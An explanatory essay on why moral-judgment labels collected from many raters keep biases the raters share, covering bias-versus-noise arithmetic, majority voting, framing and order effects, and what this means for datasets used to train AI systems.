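# Moral judgment biases shared across a population, and why averaging over many raters does not remove them

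## Raters, labels and two kinds of error

Psychologists who study morality and developers who build AI systems both collect moral judgments in bulk. They describe a situation to many people, ask each what is right or wrong in it, and treat the answers as data. A person who answers is a rater, also commonly called an annotator, labeler or crowd worker. A label is the recorded judgment on one case, and it may come from one rater or several. Aggregation is combining several raters' answers into one label.

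Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of one person's carelessness, tiredness or odd views, because the others are unlikely to err in the same way. But moral judgments also seem to shift with morally irrelevant details, such as the wording of the question, and such a shift may move most people in the same direction. In that case the shift remains in the averaged labels, and a model trained on them can learn it.

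### From a vignette to a label

Raters usually judge one thing in a vignette, a short description of a situation. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples built largely from such descriptions. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the short scenarios about everyday morality in pairs. The narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario and something not clearly wrong in the other. A binary label records whether, by commonsense standards, the narrator clearly should not have done it.

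A label with only two values cannot record how acceptable an action is. To capture these degrees, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, showed raters a picture and an action someone might take in the scene, then asked, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" Raters answered on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

Other researchers ask raters to choose between actions. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, paired actions at random and asked which of the two was less ethical. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five raters judged the library request less ethical. For another part of the dataset, instead of recruiting raters, Lourie and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether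 they were in the wrong, and counted the verdicts in the comments. They counted only direct replies to the story, partly to keep the votes more independent of each other.

There are several ways to combine the raters' answers into one. Park and colleagues take the mean of three ratings, so a 2, a 3 and a 5 become 3.33. Their raters also say whether the text, the picture or both decided the matter. These categories can't be averaged, so Park and colleagues use the majority answer, and they label the case ambiguous if each rater picks a different category. A median takes the middle rating, regardless of how far away the extreme ones are. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) combines a median with minimum levels of agreement. A test item counts as moral only if at least two thirds of the raters pick the intended better option, at least two thirds class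 the matter as moral, and the median rating of its moral character is at least 2. The paper also excludes any item that at least half the raters flag as unclear.

Datasets of moral judgments commonly require a minimum level of agreement among raters. Hendrycks and colleagues had other raters relabel their scenarios and threw out those with low agreement, because they wanted clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas. This is a sensible way to remove badly written items, but it assumes that agreement among raters is a sign of a good label. Lourie and colleagues instead keep the full split of votes, so a pair of actions on which raters divide three to two looks different from one on which they agree five to nil. A model can then learn that a case is divisive, but it cannot learn from the split whether the majority was right.

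### Why developers trust a crowd

The largest early attempt to teach a model morality from such data was Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They defend this as a "bottom-up" method, in which the model learns patterns from people's judgments of particular cases instead of being given a few principles. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for ethics that starts from many people's considered opinions.

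*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine trained on many people's moral judgments might be morally better than any one person, because individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes would average out. This applies only to idiosyncratic mistakes, because averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share.

The standard example of errors cancelling out in an average involves weight rather than morality. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct small errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, and the mean of the 787 legible guesses was also 1,197 pounds. The individual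 guesses were not especially accurate. About a quarter were below 1,162 pounds and about a quarter were above 1,236. The crowd included butchers and farmers, some of them expert, but the mean was also accurate because the high guesses offset the low ones.

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to about 1,700 people. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular answer for multiple-choice questions. On a single question, the crowd's answer ranked, on average, at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. Over a set of twenty questions on one topic, it ranked around the 85th, mostly because even people who knew the topic sometimes answered badly, and the crowd did so less often. Aggregating answers therefore helped, but the most popular answer was right on only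 about 72% of the multiple-choice questions. On the rest, a wrong answer was more popular than the right one, and a larger crowd of similar people would probably have chosen wrongly too.

Simoiu and colleagues could count those failures because each question had an answer that they could look up or wait for. Researchers have no comparable way to check a moral judgment.

### A sound scale and a heavy one

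Suppose a room of people are guessing the weight of a 20-kilo suitcase. Each person lifts it and glances at a scale with an unsteady needle before writing down a number. Five of them write 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. Four of these guesses are wrong, but the errors fall equally on both sides of the true weight, so the mean is 20.

If the scale instead reads five kilos heavy, the same five people, as careful as before, write 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27, and the mean is 25. Adding five hundred more people will only settle the mean more firmly on 25. Nobody could detect the fault from the numbers alone, because the guesses are exactly as close together as they were with the accurate scale.

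Taking a vote removes shared error no better than taking a mean. Suppose a suitcase weighs 20 kilos, the airline allows 23, and five people judge whether the suitcase is over the limit. With an accurate scale, none of them thinks it is. With one that reads too heavy, four of the five do, so the wrong answer would satisfy a two-thirds quota.

The scatter around the middle is individual error. It differs from rater to rater, or from one occasion to the next for the same rater, and it tends to cancel out when judgments are combined. The five kilos are a shared bias, an error that pushes most raters the same way on the same case and so remains after their judgments are combined. Most real judgments contain some of each, and the average squared error is exactly the sum of a part due to individual error and a part due to shared bias.

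The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made much the same distinction in *Noise*, written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, and also used a scale to illustrate it. In the version NBC New York reports, a bathroom scale that overstates your weight by two pounds every day is biased. The book uses "noise" to mean variability in judgments that should be identical. Kahneman was not happy with either word. UBS quotes a warning that "bias" can mean two different things, the average error in a set of judgments or the mental mechanism that produces errors.

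A mechanism can operate in every rater without producing a shared bias in the labels. Suppose that everyone judges members of their own group more leniently. If raters are judging a quarrel between two rival groups, and half of them come from each group, their biases run in opposite directions and largely cancel in the mean. The bias remains in the mean if all the raters come from the same group.

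It therefore matters who the raters are. Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and Park and colleagues had English-speaking raters from the United States and Britain. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, objected that the paper described its crowd as diverse without giving evidence of the raters' ages, genders or backgrounds. The revised Delphi paper has an appendix on the raters' demographics. The reply also argues that demographic variety is at best an imperfect stand-in for variety of moral views. Even a crowd with varied views offers no protection against an error that people of every background make.

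The rating procedure can also turn individual errors into shared ones. In one arm of Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own, and the crowd did worse, apparently because poor early answers pulled later ones toward them. In Park and colleagues' project, software asks raters to confirm any rating that differs by a point or more from a model's prediction. The model cannot change the ratings, but because only raters who differ from its predictions are asked to confirm, the requests could in principle nudge the whole crowd toward those predictions.

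### Five tendencies, and how to measure them

Psychologists have described a number of ways in which moral judgment might resemble the heavy scale. Five of them bear most directly on labels.

- Framing and wording: people may judge the same outcome differently when they read about lives saved than when they read about lives lost, or when a question asks whether an act is wrong instead of whether it is acceptable.
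- Order: the judgment of a case may depend on the cases that the rater judged just before it.
- Weak response to numbers: concern, or willingness to help, may grow little or not at all as the number of victims grows.
- Identifiable victims: people may be readier to help one specified person than unspecified or statistical victims.
- Own-group favoritism: people may treat members of their own group better, or judge them more mildly, than they do outsiders.

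Wording and order effects can arise in ordinary rating tasks, because every vignette has some wording and raters who work through a batch see its cases in some order. Park and colleagues have raters score several actions against the same picture in sequence. This keeps the scene fixed and makes the actions comparable, but it also means that a rater judges the third action with the first two in mind.

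To find out whether such a feature matters, a researcher changes it and leaves everything else alone. In a between-subjects design, the researcher randomly assigns each person to one version, such as lives saved or lives lost, and compares the two groups' average judgments. People don't know that another version exists, so they can't adjust their answers to it. The drawback is that each person answers only once, so the researcher can't see whether an individual's judgment changes between versions. In a within-subjects design, the same people judge both versions, so the researcher can count how many changed their judgment and in which direction. But a rater who notices that the two versions describe the same outcome may answer consistently out of pride, and the first answer can influence the second, so researchers usually vary which version comes first.

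The size of a difference means little on its own, since one study may use a five-point scale and another a hundred-point one. The usual common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings around their mean):

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If one group's average rating is 3.6, the other's is 3.3 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, then d is 0.3. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels can suggest a bigger difference than there is. If ratings follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a d of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In within-subjects studies, d also depends on the researchers' method, because some divide by the standard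 deviation of the individual changes instead of that of the ratings. When people's two answers correlate at 0.8, this method gives a d of about 0.47 for the same 0.3-point shift.

A respectable d is evidence at most that the average moved, not that most people share the bias. An average can rise by 0.3 points because everyone moved by 0.3, or because three people in ten moved by a full point and the other seven did not move. It can even rise while a sizeable minority moves the other way. For each tendency, we therefore have to ask whether the effect is real, meaning that other researchers find it again when they test enough new people, and separately whether most people show it in the same direction. If an effect is real but runs in different directions in different people, averaging over a large and mixed crowd already reduces it, because the opposing shifts partly cancel.

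More ratings cannot by themselves settle whether the effect is a mistake. Part of the answer depends on what the labels are for. Conitzer and colleagues, in the same article that raises the hope of washing out errors, point out that people can respond in consistently different ways to two descriptions of one dilemma. A machine meant to predict human judgments would have to reproduce that difference, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority of three raters as its reference label, and describes this label as a practical point of comparison, not the moral truth. Some of the five tendencies also have defenders. Many people think that a parent who puts their own child first is not making an error, but it is much harder to find anyone who will argue, after seeing both descriptions,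 that the same deaths are worse when described by the number who die than by the number who survive.

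## What averaging removes and what it leaves

The suitcase example has a general form that works for any rating on a numerical scale. It needs a reference value, meaning the answer that a rater free of error would give. Whether moral questions have such a value is a hard problem, but suppose for now that they do. Each rating then has three parts:

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the rating from rater $i$, $\theta$ is the reference value, $b$ is the shared bias and $e_i$ is that rater's individual error. Individual errors have mean zero and standard deviation $s$ over the population the raters come from. For the person who wrote 23 kilos after using the heavy scale, $\theta$ is 20, $b$ is 5 and $e_i$ is −2.

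### The error of a mean

The mean of $n$ ratings misses the reference value by $b + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the mean of the individual errors. Squaring this gives $b^2 + 2b\bar{e} + \bar{e}^2$. Now average over all the crowds of size $n$ that a researcher might have recruited. The middle term disappears, because $\bar{e}$ averages zero. If the raters err independently, the last term becomes $s^2/n$, the variance of a mean of $n$ independent errors. So the expected squared error is

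$$E\left[(\bar{x}-\theta)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Hiring more raters shrinks $s^2/n$ and does nothing to $b^2$.

Suppose that raters score the acceptability of an action from 0 to 100, that the right answer is 60, that the wording of the vignette raises everyone's rating by 5 points, and that individual errors have a standard deviation of 20. A single rater's expected squared error is 25 + 400 = 425, and its square root, about 20.6 points, is roughly the typical error. Averaging 25 raters reduces the expected squared error to 25 + 16 = 41 and the typical error to 6.4 points. With 10,000 raters, the expected squared error is 25.04 and the typical error is almost exactly 5 points. Going from 1 rater to 25 therefore removes more than two thirds of the typical error, and adding another 9,975 removes only 1.4 points more.

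The two terms are equal when $n = s^2/b^2$, which here is 16. In any larger crowd, the bias makes up more than half of the expected squared error, reaching 61% with 25 raters and 99.8% with 10,000. If the bias were only one point, it would not become the larger term until the crowd passed 400. With only three raters per case, as in Park and colleagues' picture dataset, individual error would still account for 84% of the total. Developers with small panels are therefore right to want more raters, although a model that learns from thousands of labels with the same slant in effect pools the raters who gave them.

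The usual measures of uncertainty don't detect the shared bias $b$. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the mean plus or minus two standard errors, and the standard error here, $s/\sqrt{n}$, does not depend on $b$. With 25 raters, a typical interval runs from about 57 to 73. It includes the right answer, 60, but over many repetitions only about 76% of such intervals would, instead of 95%. With 100 raters, the figure falls to 29%. With 10,000, a typical interval runs from 64.6 to 65.4, and practically no repetition of the study would produce one that includes 60. Splitting the 10,000 raters at random into two halves and comparing them, a common reliability check, would not reveal the bias either, because the two means would nearly always lie within a point of each other, both near 65.

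Replacing the mean with another kind of average does not remove a bias that all raters share. If every rating rises by five points, so does the median, and so does a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings before averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, made this argument for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as its inputs, then measured the consequences using language models in place of people. They put 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, to 15 models and collected about 2.5 million answers. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies' answers to each question had been centered on the truth. Copies of one model resemble each other far more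 than people do, so this is close to a worst case.

A passing remark can be enough to give a group of people a shared bias $b$. *Wisdom of crowds: Much ado about nothing* (2020) uses the example of guessing how many candies are in a jar. If an experimenter mentions the number 400 to one group and 800 to another, the two groups' collective guesses come out very different. Both groups are looking at the same jar, so at least one collective guess must be far from the true number.

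### Errors that run together

So far $b$ has been the same for every case, but in practice a turn of phrase might raise ratings of one case by 8 points and lower ratings of another by 3. A set of labels could even have an average bias of zero while every label was off by 5 points, half too high and half too low. Across such a set, the raters' errors correlate, so if one rater was too high on a case, the others probably were too.

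Let $r$ be the correlation between two raters' errors across cases. Let $b$ now stand for the average bias over all cases, and $s$ for the standard deviation of everything else. The variance of a sum of $n$ errors consists of $n$ variances, each equal to $s^2$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

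As $n$ grows, this falls toward $rs^2$ but not below it. With $s = 20$ and $r = 0.1$, that limit is 40, equivalent to a typical error of about 6.3 points, and $b^2$ is added to it.

We can also ask how many independent raters would give a mean with the same variance. Setting the expression equal to $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which approaches $1/r$ as the crowd grows. Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth 9.9 independent ones, and a million are still worth just under ten. At 0.5 the ceiling is two.

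The same error can appear as a shared bias on one case and as a correlation across many cases. On any one Fermi question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found essentially no correlation between the errors of copies of the same model once they had subtracted the average error on that question. Across questions, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906 because both included that average error, so thirty copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty of them equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with those models' own single-model teams, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model.

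The same arithmetic applies when language models do something closer to what human raters do and choose the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of ten such judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. People who overlook shared errors will be too sure of their results. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a statistical test that counted each vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

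Raters' errors can correlate even if the raters never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't remove any of the common causes that affect their votes, such as shared evidence, language and concepts, or heat and noise in the room. Even the Reddit commenters whose direct replies Lourie and colleagues counted had all read the same account of the quarrel, written by one of the people in it.

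Moral ratings alone are not enough to compute $r$, because $r$ is the correlation between raters' errors, and computing an error requires the reference value. The correlation between the ratings themselves is easy to compute, but a high value could mean either that raters share a bias or that they are all tracking the right answer.

### Majority votes

Many moral labels are verdicts rather than scores. The classic result for verdicts is the jury theorem, from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It applies to a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and $p$ is above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If $p$ is 0.6, one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters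 about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

When two voters join a group with an odd number of members, they can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. In that case, we can treat the other original members as tied and the remaining one as the deciding voter, who is right with probability $p$, as is each newcomer. The newcomers correct a wrong result if the deciding voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability $(1-p)p^2$. They turn a right result into a wrong one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The first probability is larger, and the majority therefore more likely to be right after they join, exactly when $p$ is greater than one half.

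When $p$ is less than one half, by the same reasoning, each added pair of raters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best group size is one. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

A moral framing effect can move a crowd's approval across 50% with little effect on any individual. Suppose that 46% of people approve of an action under one description and 54% under another. This eight-point shift is hypothetical, and it could come from eight people in a hundred changing their minds. The table shows the chance that a majority of independent raters approves under each description, with a second pair of columns for an equal shift that starts from 80%.

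| Raters | 46% approve | 54% approve | 80% approve | 88% approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 43% | 57% | 94% | 99% |
| 101 | 21% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 0.6% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The description hardly affects a single rater's verdict. But if researchers gave each description to a separate crowd of 1,001 raters, the first crowd would reject the action and the second would approve it about 99 times in 100. One of the two crowds is therefore almost certain to be wrong, whichever verdict is correct. If support starts at 80%, the same eight-point shift leaves the majority verdict unchanged. A majority vote therefore exaggerates a shared shift when opinion is nearly even and hides it when one side has a large majority. A dataset that records the share of raters who approve would show the eight-point shift in both cases.

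Requiring more than a bare majority moves the range in which a small shift in approval changes the outcome, but doesn't eliminate it. Under a two-thirds quota, a case with 46% or 54% approval would be left out of the dataset. But if the way a case was described raised approval from 62% to 70%, the label would be included because of the description, even with a large crowd of raters.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right on every question, which is never true of real sets of questions. Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on nine cases out of ten, and 40% of the time on the tenth, which contains a detail that misleads most people. A single rater is then right on 76% of the cases. A very large crowd gets nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 90%, instead of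 approaching 100% as the theorem would predict from $p = 0.76$. The crowd is more accurate than a single rater overall, but on the misleading cases it is almost never right, while a single rater is right 40% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general proof that majority voting has such a floor, a permanent error rate, exactly when something the voters have in common can push the whole group's accuracy below one half. If common influences make the voters less reliable but always leave them better than a coin toss, a larger group still converges on the right answer, only more slowly. Averaging scores, by contrast, preserves any shared error in full, even one too weak to turn a majority vote.

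The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that treating huge ones as infallible is untenable. The reason is a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and voter competence. Votes look independent only after we hold fixed everything that influences the voters jointly, including any misleading evidence. But once we hold misleading evidence fixed, we can no longer assume that voters are right more often than not.

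Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, modeled yes-or-no screening decisions and found that shared errors keep the error rate of majority voting above zero, however large the committee. They fitted an extended version of their model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. But on the questions where models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a vote among them could not expose the error.

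### The football bettors

Sports betting is a human example with a definite right answer, which is known once the game ends. Bettors on American football often bet against a point spread, a handicap on the stronger team. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) explains the system with a basketball game between the Toronto Raptors and the weaker Orlando Magic. If the spread is 10 points, a bet on the Raptors pays only if they win by more than 10, and a bet on the Magic pays if they win or lose by fewer than 10. A well-chosen spread makes the two bets about equally good.

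Bettors nevertheless prefer the favorite. In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, the psychologist Joseph Simmons explains that people first think about who will win the game, which is an easier question than the one they are betting on. The favorite comes to mind, and they seldom reconsider. Simmons had entered a forecasting contest at the Wharton School in which each entrant made 239 predictions. Every one of his colleagues picked significantly more favorites than underdogs, so the lean did not come from just a few enthusiasts.

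The habit of picking favorites costs little when spreads are accurate, since favorites beat the spread only about as often as underdogs do. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues made the habit costly by having fans bet more than $20,000 over a whole professional football season against spreads increased to put favorites at a disadvantage. A wise crowd should have picked the underdogs. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago news release about the experiment, the bettors picked favorites 89% of the time, and 83% of the time even when the researchers warned them that the spreads had been increased. The bias also grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced going with their intuition.

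This result is strong evidence against the idea that a crowd will correct itself once it is large and motivated. The bettors were interested in the sport, had money at stake, saw a final score every week and in some cases had been warned. Moral raters usually get a small fee and never find out whether they were right. The result doesn't show how often crowds are wrong in general, because the researchers designed these bets so that a known intuition would be wrong.

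Walker and colleagues found the same lean toward favorites among 248 online participants who had passed a test on how spreads work. Individuals picked the favorite 64% of the time, but the majority picked it in 34 of 44 games (77%), so taking the majority vote strengthened the lean. The lean is less clearly a mistake here than in the football experiment, because favorites beat the spread in 26 of these 44 games. However, participants were no more likely to pick the favorite in the games where it beat the spread.

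When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to estimate the difference in points between the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. So the value of $b$ depended on the question as well as the people. A crowd's record when asked one way is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be when asked another way.

### How a biased crowd can still beat its members

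Averaging is still better than relying on a single rater chosen at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of a randomly drawn member. By this definition, a crowd can be wise and still badly biased. A random member has an expected squared error of $b^2 + s^2$, and the mean of $n$ independent members has $b^2 + s^2/n$. Both include the same bias term, $b^2$, so the mean of two or more members has the smaller expected error whenever there is any individual error.

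The five people with the heavy scale were off by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 kilos. Their squared errors average 27, while the squared error of their mean is 25, so they count as a wise crowd, and still would if the scale read fifty kilos too high.

The mean may not beat a single member who is not picked at random. Suppose that four people use a scale that reads ten kilos heavy, one uses an accurate scale, and there are no other errors. Their mean is 8 kilos too high, a squared error of 64. Picking one of the five at random gives an expected squared error of 80, so the mean is better. But someone who can pick the person with the accurate scale more than 36% of the time does better on average by using that person's reading instead of the mean. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that a simple average can lose in this way when some members are more likely to be picked than others, but that some rule for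 combining the estimates, chosen in advance, will always do better than the picked individual on average. One such rule is to weight people by their chance of being picked. If the accurate person has a one-half chance of being picked and gets half the weight, the combined estimate is 5 kilos too high, a squared error of 25, compared with an expected 50 for the picked individual. Setting these weights requires some idea of who is accurate, which cannot be learned from the ratings alone.

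A majority vote can be far less accurate than the individual raters. When 46% of raters are right, a randomly chosen rater is right 46% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 randomly chosen raters is right only 0.6% of the time. Averaging scores protects against this, but only modestly. Evidence that an averaged moral label is more accurate than a typical rater would show that the raters had individual errors, but it would not rule out an enormous shared bias.

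## How to show that a moral judgment is wrong and that the error is shared

The final scores showed that the football bettors were wrong. Moral judgments can't be checked against a result like that, but some errors can still be caught by looking for contradictions. If a witness says on Monday that the getaway car was red and on Tuesday that it was blue, a lawyer who never saw the car can tell that at least one of the statements is false.

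### Errors without an answer key

In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading toward five workers, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, cites a finding by Petrinovich and O'Neill that people are more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question is worded in terms of saving the five than when it is worded in terms of killing the one. With either wording, people knew that pulling the lever would save the five and kill the one.

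Calling an act right under one description and wrong under another is a contradiction only if the wording makes no moral difference. Demaree-Cotton argues that anyone who makes a moral claim accepts premises of this kind. If you think it is wrong to turn the trolley, for example, you are committed to thinking it wrong when someone tells the story in a Scottish accent. Most people in these experiments see only one description, so they never contradict themselves. The criticism is that some who answered "wrong" would have answered "not wrong" to the other description, and one of those answers must be false.

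The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, turned this into a general argument:

1. If we form moral intuitions in conditions that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then the intuitions need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those conditions.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many conditions.
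4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those conditions our moral intuitions need outside support.

"Framing" here covers the order of cases as well as their wording. The argument is against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. For labels, whether the argument defeats intuitionism matters less than its method of finding errors without first settling what is right.

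The method does not locate the error. Suppose that large crowds give an action a mean rating of 62 under one wording and 70 under another. In the notation used earlier, the two means are $\theta + b_1$ and $\theta + b_2$, so

$$(\theta + b_2) - (\theta + b_1) = b_2 - b_1 = 8$$

The reference value $\theta$ cancels, so we can make the comparison without knowing $\theta$, but we can't learn $\theta$ from it. The right answer could be 62, 70, 66 or 30. We can conclude only that at least one of the two means is off by four points or more.

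With yes-or-no verdicts, the same reasoning gives a minimum number of mistaken people. Demaree-Cotton's survey of experiments includes one by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel in which two groups of 25 judged the trolley case as part of a series. In the group that began with the most acceptable case, 32% said the agent should not turn the trolley, compared with 68% in the group that began with the least acceptable. That makes 8 people in one group and 17 in the other, so the 50 participants were evenly split. Whichever verdict is correct, 25 of them were wrong, including the majority of one group.

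Such figures are minimums because a judgment can be consistent and still wrong. A rater who calls left-handedness immoral under every wording and in every order would pass the consistency test.

Equivalent ways of asking can also produce incompatible answers. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports six studies with 719 participants. When people rated two actions separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they rated the two together, the ranking reversed, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong.

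### When the changed feature might matter

All of these inferences assume that the changed feature is morally irrelevant, which no experiment can show. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, accept that psychology can show moral judgments to be unreliable only to the extent that they respond to factors that both sides of the debate consider irrelevant. Nearly everyone agrees that the order of cases and the choice between equivalent wordings are irrelevant. Some critics object that supposedly equivalent wordings convey different information. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, answer that whether a particular pair is equivalent has to be argued case by case, and that if the wordings really are equivalent, a change in judgment between them still reveals an error.

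Some alleged framing effects come from changing who acts. In one trolley experiment, 65% of people asked about "you" said that you may kill one person to save five, while 90% of a separate group asked about "John" said that he may. Sinnott-Armstrong considers the agent's identity irrelevant, so he treats the difference as evidence of error. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is irrelevant, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, feelings and abilities and nothing about John's. On her view, the difference may be a reasonable response.

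In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, also in Demaree-Cotton's survey, both friendship and question order affected how people judged a lie. Nick sells Kathy a used car and lies to her about a defect. Participants rated the lie with the two as strangers, as acquaintances and as friends. Most rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, and few people would call that a bias, since a friend has more reason to expect honesty. But 88% made this distinction when the strangers came first, and only 66% when the friends came first. This second difference is a bias, because the order of the questions has no bearing on how bad the lie is.

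For the same reason, the test cannot show that favoring one's own group is a mistake. A rater who judges a compatriot's offense more mildly than a foreigner's treats two cases differently, but this is inconsistent only if nationality is irrelevant, and some kinds of partiality are justified under some moral theories. Conversely, someone who would give as much to save ten people as to save ten thousand treats the two cases alike, and we need a theory of how much numbers matter to say how much the responses should have differed. A researcher can measure these tendencies as precisely as any framing effect, but also needs a moral argument to call them errors.

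### If human responses fix moral truth

So far we have assumed that raters try to report the reference value and may get it wrong. Some philosophers think that moral truth depends on human responses, roughly as whether a joke is funny depends on what makes people laugh. On the crudest version of this view, an act is wrong if most people judge it wrong. The shared bias $b$ would then be zero by definition, and a large enough survey would give the correct answers.

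Framing effects are a problem even for this version. If one random half of a population approves of an act under one description and the other half condemns it under an equivalent description, the crude view implies that the act is both wrong and not wrong. Its defenders could say that the act is wrong only relative to a description, but then the labels in a dataset hold only for the exact wording that raters saw. They could say that there is no truth where responses split in this way, but then any confident label is a mistake. Or they could count only responses given under good conditions, such as those of informed people who have seen both descriptions and thought them over. This last version makes shared bias possible again, because the judgments of a crowd that has seen one description can differ systematically from those of the same crowd after reflection. It also implies that partiality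 that survives reflection is correct, however widespread the bias looks to an impartial critic.

People who deny that moral judgments are true or false can also accept much of the argument. Demaree-Cotton notes, following Sinnott-Armstrong, that they can still call a way of judging unacceptable when it depends on irrelevant details.

Appealing to reflection works best if reflection removes inconsistencies. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them all again. In the first round, 62% of the pairs received two different ratings. On the second attempt, people removed the difference completely in 46% of those pairs and left it unchanged in 30%. They resolved more inconsistencies when they saw the two cases together on one screen (52%) than when they saw them one after another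 again (38%). Additionally asking people whether their first answers were consistent made no significant further difference, and many who admitted an inconsistency left it in place.

Reflection therefore makes people's judgments more consistent, but a large share of those judgments remain inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't determine which answer is right. Someone who rated one case 2 and its equivalent 5 can become consistent by rating both 2 or both 5. If half the raters settle on 2 and half on 5, people who think reflective responses determine moral truth still have no single response to treat as the right one.

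### What a difference between two groups can hide

McDonald and colleagues call it an open question whether framing shifts everyone's judgments a little or a few people's judgments a lot, because a between-subjects experiment cannot distinguish the two.

Demaree-Cotton tried to work out what group differences show about individuals. Framing can have some effect on intuitions without making them unreliable, because a process that goes wrong once in a thousand cases is still a good one. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore needs evidence that frames are likely to determine people's verdicts, meaning that a person would have given an incompatible verdict if the frame alone had been different.

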